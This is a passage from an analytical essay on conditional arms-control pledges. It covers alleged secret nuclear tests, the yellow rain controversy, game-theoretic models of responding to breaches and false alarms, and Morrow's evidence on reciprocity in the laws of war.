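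China called the accusation groundless and said that the United States was inventing a pretext for its own tests. The United States had suspected China before this event. In 2019 the State Department reported that China had probably carried out "nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments" the year before, though it did not conclude that China had broken the ban. It later complained that China had blocked access to data from monitoring stations, as PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* notes. Both a state hiding tests and a secretive state that had conducted none would have reason to block that access.

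The State Department has also accused Russia of activities inconsistent with a "zero yield" standard, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. Russia says it observes its moratorium. Its envoy in Vienna, Mikhail Ulyanov, complained in November 2026 that the Americans don't bother with proof, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026).

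### Do very small explosions count?

The treaty bans every nuclear explosion but doesn't define one. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the five long-established nuclear powers all take the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. On this reading, a test with a yield equivalent to ten tons of TNT is a clear breach, and so is one equivalent to a few kilograms. Some American critics of the treaty have long doubted that Russia and China accept so strict a limit.

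The United States itself carries out subcritical experiments in Nevada, in which conventional explosives compress plutonium without starting a chain reaction. These experiments are allowed, but from a distance they can be hard to distinguish from a forbidden test with a tiny yield. An accuser may therefore misjudge what happened in a tunnel, or judge it correctly but apply a rule that its rival interprets differently.

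Trump's phrase "on an equal basis" is similarly ambiguous. It could mean more subcritical experiments, a secret explosion of ten tons, or a full-scale test, which would go far beyond anything the United States has accused China of doing in 2020.

### Would the evidence justify an American test?

A full-scale American test could do great harm if the accusation is false. In April 2026 Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, warned of a spiral of tests that "may never be able to be stopped", AP reported. The United States would probably lose from such a spiral because China, which has carried out only 45 nuclear tests compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, has more to learn from new ones.

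If the United States keeps refraining from tests, by contrast, it loses only what it could have gained or prevented by testing. If China learned something useful from a ten-ton explosion in 2020, an American test now would not take that knowledge away. *L* would be larger if China were using a series of secret tests to develop better warheads and the United States needed tests to keep up. DiNanno did allege that China was preparing further tests with larger yields.

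If needless testing would do ten times as much harm as misplaced restraint, the United States should be at least 91 per cent sure before it tests. A weak signal from one station doesn't justify nearly that much confidence. The American government may have secret intelligence that would make it more confident, but other governments can't check it. They also have to consider that an administration that had already announced tests may have been looking for a justification.

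The United States took a more useful step on 30 September 2026, when it set off conventional explosives underground to get better at detecting small nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) explains in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the experiment imitated the method China is accused of using. If seismologists learn what a muffled explosion looks like, they can catch more real tests and mistake fewer earthquakes for them.

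In August 1997 American officials mistakenly suspected a Russian nuclear test after a small tremor near the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. Independent seismologists placed the tremor under the sea, well away from the test site, and a panel convened by the CIA later agreed that it had not been a test there.

### Russia's condition and the Shenzhen summit

Russia withdrew its ratification of the test ban in 2023 but said it would not test unless the United States did. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov repeated this condition after Trump's order. Ulyanov stated a broader condition on 15 November 2026, saying that Russia would have to respond if the United States "or other states" tested. According to Comănescu's *Tensiuni nucleare la nivel global* (2026), he also thought it too optimistic to rule out a return to testing.

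An American test prompted by a false alarm would still give Russia a real ground for release from its pledge. Ulyanov's wording could also cover the test that the United States says China carried out in 2020, though Russia has not made that argument and dismisses the American charges.

Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen four days later. They declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. According to Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026), a senior State Department official has not ruled out a full-scale American nuclear test, which would be the first since 1992. None of the commitments Croucher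 quotes deals with testing, so the order, the accusations and Russia's condition all appear to stand.

### Yellow rain

A party learns very little from a warning sign that innocent causes produce as often as a breach does. In September 1981 the US secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced physical evidence that the Soviet Union's allies were using fungal poisons in South-East Asia. If they were, they were using weapons that the Biological Weapons Convention banned. Refugees from Laos, many of them Hmong, had described aircraft spraying a yellow substance, followed by sickness and death. An American university laboratory had found the poisons on a leaf and stem from Cambodia.

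The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that samples of the yellow spots were full of pollen. The pollen had lost its protein, as if something had digested it, and they concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees. In Thailand in 1984, Meselson and the bee specialist Thomas Seeley were caught in a shower of these droppings. American and British military laboratories tested many more samples without confirming that they contained the poisons. When an American team interviewed refugees again, it could not confirm the attacks.

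If bees leave yellow spots on leaves whether or not anyone has attacked, someone who was 10 per cent sure that an attack had happened should still be 10 per cent sure after seeing a thousand spots. The interviews had a similar weakness. Investigators had mostly spoken to refugees who already claimed to have witnessed attacks, so more interviews didn't provide more independent evidence.

Defenders of the accusation reply that bees can't explain the reported deaths or the traces of poison that some laboratories found in victims' blood. Sceptics blame disease, ordinary weapons, natural moulds and laboratory error. The United States has never withdrawn the accusation, but most scientists who have studied the samples reject it. Supporters of new American chemical weapons cited the accusation in making their case.

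Meselson's own record shows why sceptics should not be trusted too readily. He at first thought it plausible that contaminated meat had caused the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, as the Soviet Union claimed. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city, and in 1994 the team showed that the anthrax had drifted through the air from the military laboratory.

### Why the Soviet Union doubted Nixon

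Soviet officials made the opposite mistake about the United States. Ken Alibek and his colleagues thought Nixon's renunciation of germ weapons was a sham. They worked in a programme that their own government denied, so they naturally assumed that the Americans had one too.

The Soviets also had some evidence of an American violation. In 1975 a Senate committee revealed that CIA officials had kept about eleven grams of shellfish poison in defiance of Nixon's orders. This was a real violation, but far from an arsenal. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff later argued that the United States had strengthened Soviet suspicions by using double agents to pass Moscow false reports of a secret germ programme. If he is right, the United States itself made a Soviet false alarm more likely.

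Someone who is already convinced of a breach may remain convinced after an inspection finds nothing. Suppose a Soviet general was 80 per cent sure that the Americans had a hidden programme, and thought inspectors would miss it half the time. If they found nothing, he should still be 67 per cent sure. Alibek visited American sites in December 1991 and came away convinced that the programme had ended, but by his account his superiors wanted a report saying that it continued.

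Soviet commanders had their own reasons for wanting germ weapons, and suspicion of the United States may have made it easier to defend a decision they preferred. These suspicions therefore don't prove that the Soviet programme was a response to an imagined American one.

### Who should judge?

A government that decides for itself whether its rival has broken the pledge can act quickly and use intelligence that it can't share. But it may want the weapon for other reasons, and others would suffer some of the harm if it's wrong. It could at least publish what evidence it can, say what would change its mind and let officials who don't want the weapon challenge the finding.

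A joint commission lets the accused answer in private. In the 1970s Soviet and American officials used one to settle several complaints under their arms-control treaties, including a Soviet complaint about shelters over American missile silos. But neither side could outvote the other, and when the United States complained in 1983 about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, the Soviet Union insisted that it was for tracking satellites. Only in 1989 did the Soviet Union admit that the radar violated the treaty limiting missile defences. A commission works best for clearing up misunderstandings and is less useful when a government is determined to lie.

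Outside inspectors have less reason to favour either side, and they can clear a party of suspicion as well as find a breach. Rudaw reported that Floyd used the CTBTO's analysis to reject social media claims that two tremors in Iran in late 2024 were secret nuclear tests. But inspectors need access. If the test ban were in force, any party could request an inspection at Lop Nur, which would go ahead if 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council agreed. Inspectors could look for a cavity, traces of drilling and radioactive gases. The most useful gases decay within days or months, so inspectors would have had a much better chance of finding evidence in the summer of 2020 than after the American accusation nearly six years later.

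Under the treaty, inspectors would report the facts and governments would decide how to respond. This division is sensible because seismologists can estimate *p*, the probability of a breach, better than ministers can, but have no special authority to judge how much a needless test or a missed breach would matter. Ministers could agree on a threshold for *p* before an alarm, when they don't yet know which threshold would suit them.

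The treaty can't enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States and China, but those two could let in each other's experts before then. In 2023 Jill Hruby, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, said the United States was open to an arrangement in which countries would bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments. Such visits could not establish what happened in June 2020, but they would make it harder to hide a small test or to mistake a permitted experiment for one.

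## Which response to a breach best keeps both sides to the pledge?

Better detectors would give A fewer false alarms, but A would still have to decide how to respond to the alarms it gets. If A responds too mildly, B may find that it benefits from cheating, but if A responds too harshly, one mistake could end a pledge that both sides were keeping. Game theorists study this trade-off with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and each would gain in the short run by refusing.

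### The game

Suppose A and B decide in each round, say once a year, whether to deploy W. If both hold back, each gets the reward, *R* = 3. If one deploys alone, it gets the temptation payoff, *T* = 5, and the other gets the sucker's payoff, *S* = 0. If both deploy, each gets the punishment payoff, *P* = 1. In any single round, each party gets more by deploying, whatever the other does, but both get more if both hold back than if both deploy.

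In a single round, neither side would have a selfish reason to keep the pledge. Repeating the game creates one, because A can respond later to what B does now. How much that response matters to B depends on B's discount factor, δ, which is the weight B gives to the next round's payoffs compared with this round's. If δ is 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round is worth 2.7 now. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that δ can also stand for the probability that the game continues. A government that expects to lose power soon therefore has a low δ.

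Suppose A treats any breach as releasing it permanently. If B keeps the pledge, it gets 3 in every round. If B breaks it, B gets 5 once and 1 in every later round. Keeping the pledge pays if:

*R* / (1 − δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P* / (1 − δ)

This rearranges to δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*) = 2/4 = 0.5. The threat of permanent release therefore deters B if B gives the next round at least half the weight of this one.

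If A instead retaliates for one round while B returns to restraint, B gets 5 and then 0, rather than 3 in both rounds. B gains nothing from a single breach if *T* + δ*S* ≤ *R* + δ*R*, which means δ ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *S*) = 2/3. The milder response therefore works only if the rival is more patient than the harsher response requires.

It also works only because B holds back while A retaliates. If B kept its W in place during that round, it would get 5 and then 1, and would gain from the breach if it discounted the future at all. If both sides deploy during the retaliation, it has to last longer.

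| A's response to a breach | Lowest δ at which it deters B |
|---|---|
| Permanent release | 0.50 |
| Both deploy for three rounds, then both hold back | 0.54 |
| Both deploy for two rounds, then both hold back | 0.62 |
| A deploys for one round while B holds back | 0.67 |
| Both deploy for one round, then both hold back | 1.00 |

These figures assume that A discovers a breach before the next round. If B can benefit from a secret breach for *k* rounds, permanent release deters it only if δ to the power *k* is at least 0.5. With δ at 0.9, B would be deterred if it expected to keep the breach secret for six years, but not seven. If B's first W could stop A from ever deploying one, A could not threaten B with anything in later rounds.

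### One mistake between two careful players

Permanent release is the strongest deterrent but the worst response to mistakes, because a single false alarm ends the pledge for good. If A has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round, the pledge has a 0.60 probability (0.95¹⁰) of surviving ten rounds and a 0.36 probability of surviving twenty, even if nobody cheats.

Tit for tat seems more forgiving. A player using it holds back in the first round and then copies the other side's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980, the second against more than 60 other programs. But the programs in those tournaments never misread each other's moves. Suppose A and B both use tit for tat, and A has a false alarm after the first round.

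| Round | A | B | Payoffs (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | holds back | holds back | 3, 3 |
| 2 | deploys, after a false alarm | holds back | 5, 0 |
| 3 | holds back | deploys | 0, 5 |
| 4 | deploys | holds back | 5, 0 |
| 5 | holds back | deploys | 0, 5 |

They now take turns retaliating for each other's last move, and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. Only another mistake can break the pattern, and it is as likely to leave both sides deploying as to leave both holding back. If mistakes continue, the two sides spend about half their time alternating, a quarter in mutual restraint and a quarter with both weapons deployed, for an average of (*R* + *P* + *S* + *T*) / 4, or 2.25. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the long-run average is the same for any error rate above zero and below one half. This is because when mistakes are rarer, mutual restraint lasts longer but also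 takes longer to return.

### Generosity and its price

A could instead ignore a fraction *q* of breaches. B would then gain 2 from a single breach in the first round and lose 3 in the next if A retaliated. If B doesn't discount the future, it gains nothing on average from the breach as long as 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so A can ignore up to a third of breaches. If both sides ignored a third, a mistake would lead to only two retaliations on average before one side let a breach pass.

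Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund arrived at the same rate by simulation in 1992. *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Núñez Rodríguez and Neves, 2015) describes the simulation, which began with 99 randomly chosen strategies and one very close to tit for tat, and let the more successful strategies spread. At first the least cooperative strategy did best. Once few strategies were left for it to exploit, near-tit-for-tat overtook it, and finally the strategy closest to forgiving one breach in three displaced all the others. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved a similar result for a simpler population of three strategies. They also found that, with these payoffs, players who forgive slightly more than a third of breaches can still eliminate habitual cheats but no longer displace players close to tit for tat.

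The one-third figure depends on the assumptions. With δ at 0.9, A can safely ignore only about 26 per cent of breaches, because B gives less weight to the retaliation. The philosopher Patrick Grim found a best rate of two thirds when players interact only with their neighbours. A also has just one rival, which may study A's habits. If B learns that A never retaliates for a first breach, it can cheat in every other round and average a payoff of 4.

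A government is unlikely to decide at random whether to overlook a missile. It could wait for a second sign of a breach before retaliating. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found that successful players in a noisy laboratory game let a first defection pass. It could also retaliate once and then try restraint again. In *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013) found that a strategy of this kind dominated the cooperative outcome when players moved in turn and made errors, as governments usually do. But it was also stable for everybody to always defect, or for a single defection to end cooperation for good.

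### Contrition

Under forgiveness, the injured side decides whether to retaliate. Under contrition, the side that made the mistake accepts one round of retaliation without retaliating in turn. If A deploys by mistake, B deploys in the next round while A holds back, and then both hold back again. Over those two rounds, each side receives a payoff of 5 once and 0 once. If A cheats deliberately, it faces the same retaliation and can't rely on B's generosity.

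In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared the two repairs in tournaments and simulations. Generous tit for tat did very well against players that had not adapted to errors. Against players that had adapted, contrite tit for tat restored cooperation even faster and without the risk of exploitation. A third strategy, Pavlov, repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. Two Pavlov players recover from a mistake within two rounds, but against a player that always cheats, Pavlov cooperates every other round. Wu and Axelrod concluded that Pavlov was not robust, although strategies close to it dominated most of the cooperative outcomes in Nowak and Sigmund's later simulations.

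A strategy's tournament ranking depends on which other strategies are entered. When researchers repeated Axelrod's tournament about twenty years later, tit for tat came fourteenth out of fifty. A pledging state faces one rival, so it learns more from that rival's likely payoffs than from tournament rankings.

Contrition also requires A to know that it made a mistake. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, as when a local commander deploys W without orders. After a false alarm, however, A thinks its deployment is justified, so it sees B's retaliation as a second breach, and the exchange continues. A can be contrite only after someone shows it that the object under the tarpaulin was a crane. Inspectors can therefore help even if they arrive too late to prevent the first retaliation.

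Different mistakes call for different remedies. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) examines how well states can slow an arms race by acting alone, by bargaining through their actions, or by negotiating. It considers four sources of uncertainty: deliberate misrepresentation, poor intelligence, problems of interpretation and problems of control.

If A has poor intelligence, it should work harder to confirm alarms and be slower to retaliate. If A knows what B did but not whether B's launcher counts as deployed, more satellite pictures won't help, and the two governments need to agree on what "deployed" means. If B has lost control of a commander, B can withdraw the weapon and accept a limited response. A lying government could exploit any of these responses by claiming an accident after every breach. A would have to ask for something that an honest government could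 provide more easily than a lying one, such as access to the site and the commander's dismissal.

### Suspension for a fixed period

The parties can also limit the damage by deciding in advance how long a release will last. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Members can see the market price but not each other's output, and the price may fall because somebody has cheated or because customers are buying less. When the price falls below a set level, all the members compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output.

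In this model the threat of a price war deters all cheating, so every price war results from weak demand. The firms know this but still start price wars, because cheating would become profitable if they stopped. A faces the same problem. If its threat deters B completely, every apparent breach is a false alarm, and A has to retaliate against a rival it has good reason to think innocent. A rule that lets A act only when it is fairly sure of a breach would forbid this. Deterrence can therefore require retaliation that neither the law nor an ordinary sense of fairness would excuse.

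Suppose δ is 0.9, both sides can see every alarm, a real breach always sets one off, and false alarms occur in 5 per cent of rounds without cheating. If the first alarm releases both sides permanently, the pledge is worth as much to each as a steady 2.38 a round. If an alarm releases them for only two rounds, the pledge is worth 2.84, and keeping it is still slightly better than cheating. A one-round release would preserve more mutual restraint if both sides kept the pledge, but it would not deter B, so two rounds is the shortest release that works on these assumptions.

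A and B would both need to see the alarm, as every member of a cartel sees the price. If only A saw it, B would mistake A's suspension for a breach. A joint inspectorate could solve this by publishing its findings. People may also find it hard to end a suspension on schedule. *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion* reports a laboratory test in which price wars looked more permanent than temporary.

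### Would A really follow?

A threat deters B only if B expects A to carry it out. With the payoffs so far, A has some reason to respond to a lasting breach by deploying W too, because it gets 1 if it does and 0 if it holds back.

Suppose instead that *S* is 1 and *P* is 0. Perhaps W is so prone to accidents that a second one near the border would leave A worse off, even if B already has one there. A then does better by holding back than by following B, so it gains nothing from being released. B can see this and may breach the pledge without expecting A to respond in kind. For example, a right to retaliate with germ weapons would have gained the United States little after 1969.

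A might still follow to make B stop. If B would eventually withdraw its W, A would give up 1 in each round of the dispute to get 3 in every round afterwards. With δ at 0.9, this is worthwhile if B gives way within ten rounds. But B has no reason to give way if it thinks it can outlast A, and if B never gives way, A has only harmed itself. In such a case A has a use only for temporary pressure, not for a permanent freedom to deploy.

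Even with the original payoffs, a threat of permanent release is less credible than it looks. Once both sides have deployed, each gets 1 per round, though both could get 3. B can propose a fresh start, and A gains by agreeing. If B expects A to agree at once, B has little to lose from a breach.

A can avoid this by insisting that B withdraw its W first and hold back for one round while A keeps its own in place. B would get 0 in that round and A would get 5, so A would have no reason to waive the demand. B would still accept if its discount factor δ were at least 1/3, because mutual restraint would follow. If B still owed compensation, A could justify its delay in withdrawing as a countermeasure.

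Tit for tat has a related weakness. Suppose B breaches by mistake, and A expects B to answer any retaliation. If A forgives, it gets 3 in every round. If it retaliates, its payoff alternates between 5 and 0, starting with 5. Forgiving is better for A when its δ is above 2/3, but one-round retaliation deters B only if B's δ is at least 2/3. So if the two sides are equally patient, and patient enough for the threat to work, A would usually rather not carry it out. Contrition solves this problem because if B accepts the retaliation without answering it, A gets 5 for one round and then returns to 3.

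### When both sides prefer restraint

So far B has wanted to deploy W even if A holds back, but some rivals may not want to. Suppose that *T* is only 2, because W is expensive and worth having mainly as protection against a rival's. Each side then prefers to hold back if the other does, and deploys only for fear that the other will.

Let *x* be the probability, in A's view, that B will hold back in the next round. On average, A gets 3*x* by holding back and 2*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + *x*, by deploying, so it should hold back if *x* is at least 0.5. To keep the pledge, B needs some confidence that A will hold back, but it doesn't need a threat.

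Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, distinguish three ways in which such confidence can fail. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the rival wants or can do. Misperception is a faulty view of what it has done. Misunderstanding arises from uncertainty about what each side believes about the other. Suppose B learns that A's sensors have raised an alarm. B knows it has deployed nothing, but it may expect A to think otherwise and deploy. If so, B deploys to protect itself, and A takes this as proof that the alarm was real. The repeated version of their model, in which each side gradually learns about the other, allows for spirals, lasting traps and cycles of conflict.

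A harsh threat is of little use in this game and makes false alarms more dangerous. A would do better to tell B about the alarm, invite an inspection and promise to hold back in the meantime. If B has deployed, A loses one point by holding back for another round, because it scores 0 instead of 1. If B has not, A may save a pledge worth 3 points in every round.

A may not know whether B deployed out of fear or to gain an advantage, because B would claim to be afraid in either case. To find out, A could hold back for a round after B has deployed and see whether B withdraws. A frightened B would gain by withdrawing once it believed that A would keep the pledge. A greedy B would normally keep the capability deployed, though it might withdraw briefly to win A's trust before a larger breach.

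### What the pledge should say about release

B can tell from A's wording which of these responses to expect. If A pledges unconditionally never to deploy W, and B believes it, a greedy B can get 5 in every round. The pledge then needs some other deterrent, such as sanctions that reduce B's payoff by at least 2 a round. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention depend on such deterrents. But an unconditional pledge is the most reassuring, because B knows that no false alarm can release A. A can still break its word, but it can't use B's conduct as a pretext. This may be enough to stop a B that would deploy only out of fear.

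A precise release clause might read: "A will not deploy W unless the joint inspectors find that B has deployed one, and then for no more than two years." B can work out what it would lose by a breach and what it may safely do. Other governments can compare A's conduct with its words, as they could with the Soviet test pledge of 1959. But B can come close to a breach without committing one. If B could get 4 a round by testing W and half-finishing the launch sites, it would prefer that to the 3 it gets from full restraint. A can reduce this problem by adding steps to the clause, so that B's tests free A to test and only B's deployment frees A to deploy.

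A vague clause might commit A to restraint "as long as B respects the spirit of the arrangement". B can't tell how far it can go without releasing A, so it may stay further from a breach. But B also can't tell what would keep A bound, since A might want W for other reasons and cite something harmless as its release.

If that chance is *e* in each round and the release is permanent, the threat deters B only if δ(1 − *e*) is at least 0.5. A patient B, with δ at 0.9, would keep the pledge unless *e* rose above 44 per cent, while the limit for an impatient B, with δ at 0.6, would be 17 per cent. Occasional pretexts therefore need not destroy deterrence, at least if A gains no head start from them. But they shorten the pledge's life just as false alarms do, and if B expects a pretext to catch it unprepared, it may build launch sites as insurance, giving A new grounds for suspicion.

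The one real advantage of a vague clause for A is that A can overlook a breach without seeming weak. But a precise clause can also allow this, if it permits A to deploy without requiring it to. Eisenhower chose to overlook a breach in 1958.

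## Do breaches in practice lead the other side to follow?

Eisenhower did not respond in kind to the Soviet tests of November 1958, whereas Britain responded to German gas attacks with its own. To find out how states at war usually react, the political scientist James Morrow compiled data on how they have kept and broken the laws of war. In *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he argued that treaties on war restrain states because each side can respond to the other's violations. He describes the data in more detail in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), a draft of his 2014 book *Order within Anarchy*.

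### A century of violations

Morrow's data cover all wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the Gulf War of 1991, according to New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*. He divides each war into pairs of opponents, such as the United States and Japan in the Second World War, and scores each side's conduct towards the other on nine issues, including gas and germ weapons, prisoners and civilians. He multiplies a score for the severity of violations by one for their frequency, and sorts the results into four levels: full compliance, high compliance, low compliance and noncompliance. Noncompliance means that major violations were so common that the rule hardly mattered.

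Some of these violations broke no promise, because the researchers judged conduct throughout the century by the most recent treaty or draft treaty, whether or not the state had accepted it. Italy's bombing of Ethiopian civilians counts as a violation, for example, although no treaty on bombing has ever come into force.

Excluding declarations of war, which a state can hardly answer in kind, the two sides were at the same level of compliance in 54 per cent of cases and within one level of each other in 93 per cent. Because states complied fairly well most of the time, these figures would have been about 33 and 78 per cent even if the two sides had behaved independently.

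The two sides' conduct matches least closely when one side behaves worst. In the 60 cases where one side almost entirely ignored a rule, the other side did the same in only 12, committed frequent major violations in 24, and complied fully or largely in 24. Morrow concludes that the two sides' conduct is correlated but is not tit for tat.

### Gas, prisoners and civilians

The pattern varies between issues. The percentages below, calculated from Morrow's counts, show how often both sides in a pair committed violations when at least one side did.

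| Issue | Pairs of opponents | At least one side violated the rule | Both sides did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas and germ weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 (39%) |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 (42%) |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 | 27 (45%) |
| The wounded | 59 | 57 | 40 (70%) |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 15 (71%) |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 (78%) |
| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 (90%) |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 29 (91%) |

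Across all pairs, the two sides' conduct is most similar on gas and germ weapons, differing by an average of 0.24 levels, compared with 0.64 for prisoners and 0.69 for civilians. This is mainly because neither side used such weapons in 79 of the 102 pairs. Where at least one side did, the average difference rises to 1.04 levels, the largest for any issue. In most of those pairs the other side never followed, often because, like Ethiopia, it had no gas.

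Nine pairs are also too few to support a general rule about gas, and a single doubtful case could affect the result. Morrow, for example, treats Iran's disputed use of gas against Iraq as established.

The high figures for prisoners and civilians need even more caution, because some of the apparent matching comes from the researchers' assumptions. When they had no information about one side, they assumed it had committed occasional major violations against civilians, prisoners and the wounded, because even disciplined armies commit some. For gas and germ weapons they assumed the opposite, since other scholars had investigated most allegations. They dropped a pair only if they had assumed both sides' scores.

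Soldiers can also kill prisoners or loot houses without orders, but they can't use gas unless their commanders supply it. Two badly disciplined armies may therefore both mistreat civilians without either responding to the other. Morrow finds that compliance is worse on issues where individual soldiers have more opportunity to break the rules. He attributes this partly to noise, meaning a government can't easily tell whether its enemy ordered a violation or failed to prevent it.

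### Who moved first?

Each score covers a whole war, so it doesn't show who broke a rule first. Both sides may behave badly because the war is bitter, rather than in response to each other. If each side does respond to the other, a simple comparison of their scores will exaggerate the effect of either side's conduct.

Morrow (2009), in *Modeling Minutia*, a technical companion to the draft, tries to solve this problem with instrumental variables. Roughly, he predicts B's conduct from B's characteristics, such as its form of government, and then tests whether the predicted conduct helps explain A's. On a scale from 1 to 16, each additional point of misconduct by B raises A's score by about 0.33 points. If both states had ratified the relevant treaty, the increase is about 0.65 points. These estimates give more weight to well-documented cases, but the effect was positive in all twelve versions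 of the test.

This method works only if B's form of government affects A's conduct solely through B's conduct, and that is doubtful. For example, A might treat a democracy's soldiers well because it hopes for a lenient peace, and a researcher using the test would wrongly attribute that treatment to the democracy's own good conduct.

Morrow also collected the dates of first violations where he could find them. He estimates that once one side has violated a rule, the other has a more than 40 per cent chance of doing so the next day and about a 95 per cent chance of doing so within a month. These figures come from a fitted statistical curve and are hard to reconcile with his own counts. In 121 of the 398 pairs with any violation, or 30 per cent, the other side never committed a violation on that issue during the war. Lacking the capability can also delay a response, as when Britain took five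 months to answer the German gas attack at Ypres.

Even a violation that quickly follows the other side's may not be retaliation. First violations are most likely at the start of a war, so two armies might both begin looting in the first week for unrelated reasons. Morrow acknowledges that the dates of violations can't establish why the other side followed.

Motives can be unclear even when the order of events is known. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce Japan's surrender, Japanese officers at Fukuoka beheaded seventeen captured American airmen. They acted under a law that treated air raids on Japan as crimes, and one of them later testified that the law was meant to prevent further raids. The raids had already ended, so the killings look much more like revenge than an attempt to restore a rule.

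### Does it matter that both sides ratified?

Morrow thinks that when both sides ratify a treaty, each learns that the other will match its compliance and respond to its violations. A simple comparison shows little sign of this. States complied fully in 42 per cent of cases when both sides had ratified the treaty and in 39 per cent when they had not.

His regressions, which adjust for the issue, the states' relative power and other factors, show a larger effect. Joint ratification is associated with better compliance and roughly doubles the strength of one side's response to the other, though states also respond to each other without it.

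Some of his supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. On the issues that commanders control most closely, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of pairs where both had ratified the relevant treaty, but only 37 per cent of pairs where neither had. The second group includes all 80 bombing pairs, because there was no treaty on bombing to ratify. Without them, both sides complied fully in 24 of the remaining 39 pairs, or 62 per cent, so the pairs with joint ratification no longer do better. He still finds an association between joint ratification and better compliance in regressions that leave out bombing, but this could be because states ratify the treaties they already expect to keep.

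States seem to respond to a breach only on the same issue. If using gas led the enemy to mistreat prisoners, unusually bad conduct by one side on gas should go with unusually bad conduct by the other on prisoners. Morrow tested 28 such pairs of issues and found five associations at the 10 per cent significance level, compared with about three expected by chance. In two of the five, worse conduct by one side went with better conduct by the other. He calls this evidence weak, and it doesn't exclude retaliation across issues in particular wars. But it gives little reason to think that states often use the kind of freedom Britain and France reserved in 1939, which could have let a submarine attack release them from their pledge on bombing.

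### Where the other side did not follow

In 16 of the 533 pairs, Morrow lists one side as keeping a rule that the other seriously violated. Several of the restrained states had little means of responding. Ethiopia, North Korea and North Vietnam had their cities bombed but could not bomb their enemies' cities in return.

Some parties could have responded in kind to a breach but chose not to. The United Nations forces in Korea continued to treat enemy wounded humanely although North Korea and China did not do the same. During the First World War, Russia did not answer Turkish atrocities against Armenians by attacking Turkish civilians on a similar scale. Russia wanted to protect the Armenians and recruited soldiers from among them, and killing Turkish civilians would not have helped it do either.

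The American submarine campaign against Japan is harder to explain by reciprocity. Within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States began sinking Japanese merchant ships without warning. It depended on its own merchant ships to carry troops and supplies across the Pacific, so Japan could have done great damage by responding in kind. Morrow notes that Japan did not use its submarines against Allied merchant shipping. Japan's navy had trained its submarine crews mainly to attack warships, and it largely kept to those targets.

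*Cooperation under Fire* (1995), by the political scientist Jeffrey Legro, offers an explanation for this kind of case. It compares submarine warfare, strategic bombing and gas in the Second World War, mainly between Britain and Germany. Legro argues that each military's organisational culture, its established beliefs about how to fight, shaped what its government wanted to do. On this view, a government whose officers already favour a weapon is likely to follow a rival's breach, and may escalate even without a breach. If its officers dislike the weapon, the government is more likely to treat a breach as an accident or respond in another way.

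German submarine commanders had prepared to attack merchant shipping and pressed for fewer restrictions, while the British navy saw submarines largely as support for its battle fleet. The British air force, by contrast, had built its identity around long-range bombing, while the German air force gave more attention to supporting the army. Neither military had much enthusiasm for gas.

Legro's account explains why the same two governments followed different paths with different weapons, which their general hostility or respect for law cannot easily explain. But he studies only a few cases, and for gas, his explanation and fear of retaliation both predict restraint. Morrow rejects cultural explanations of how states treated prisoners in the world wars and favours reciprocity instead.

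The two explanations can work together. An enemy's breach gives a government a reason to respond, and the plans of its own military affect whether the government has a response ready and wants to use it. This would explain why a state may follow a breach with a weapon it had been preparing anyway, as the Soviet Union did when it cited French nuclear tests in 1961.

### Asking the public

Survey experiments avoid the problem of who moved first because researchers randomly choose which respondents read that the enemy broke a rule. If those respondents differ from the others in their support for breaking the rule too, the difference must come from the enemy's breach or from what respondents infer from it.

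*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), which reports one of the best-known surveys about nuclear weapons, does not make this comparison. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 people, and that the resulting invasion of Iran had stalled. Respondents could continue the invasion, in which 20,000 American soldiers would die, or launch a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the strike, and about 48 per cent still preferred it when it would kill two million civilians.

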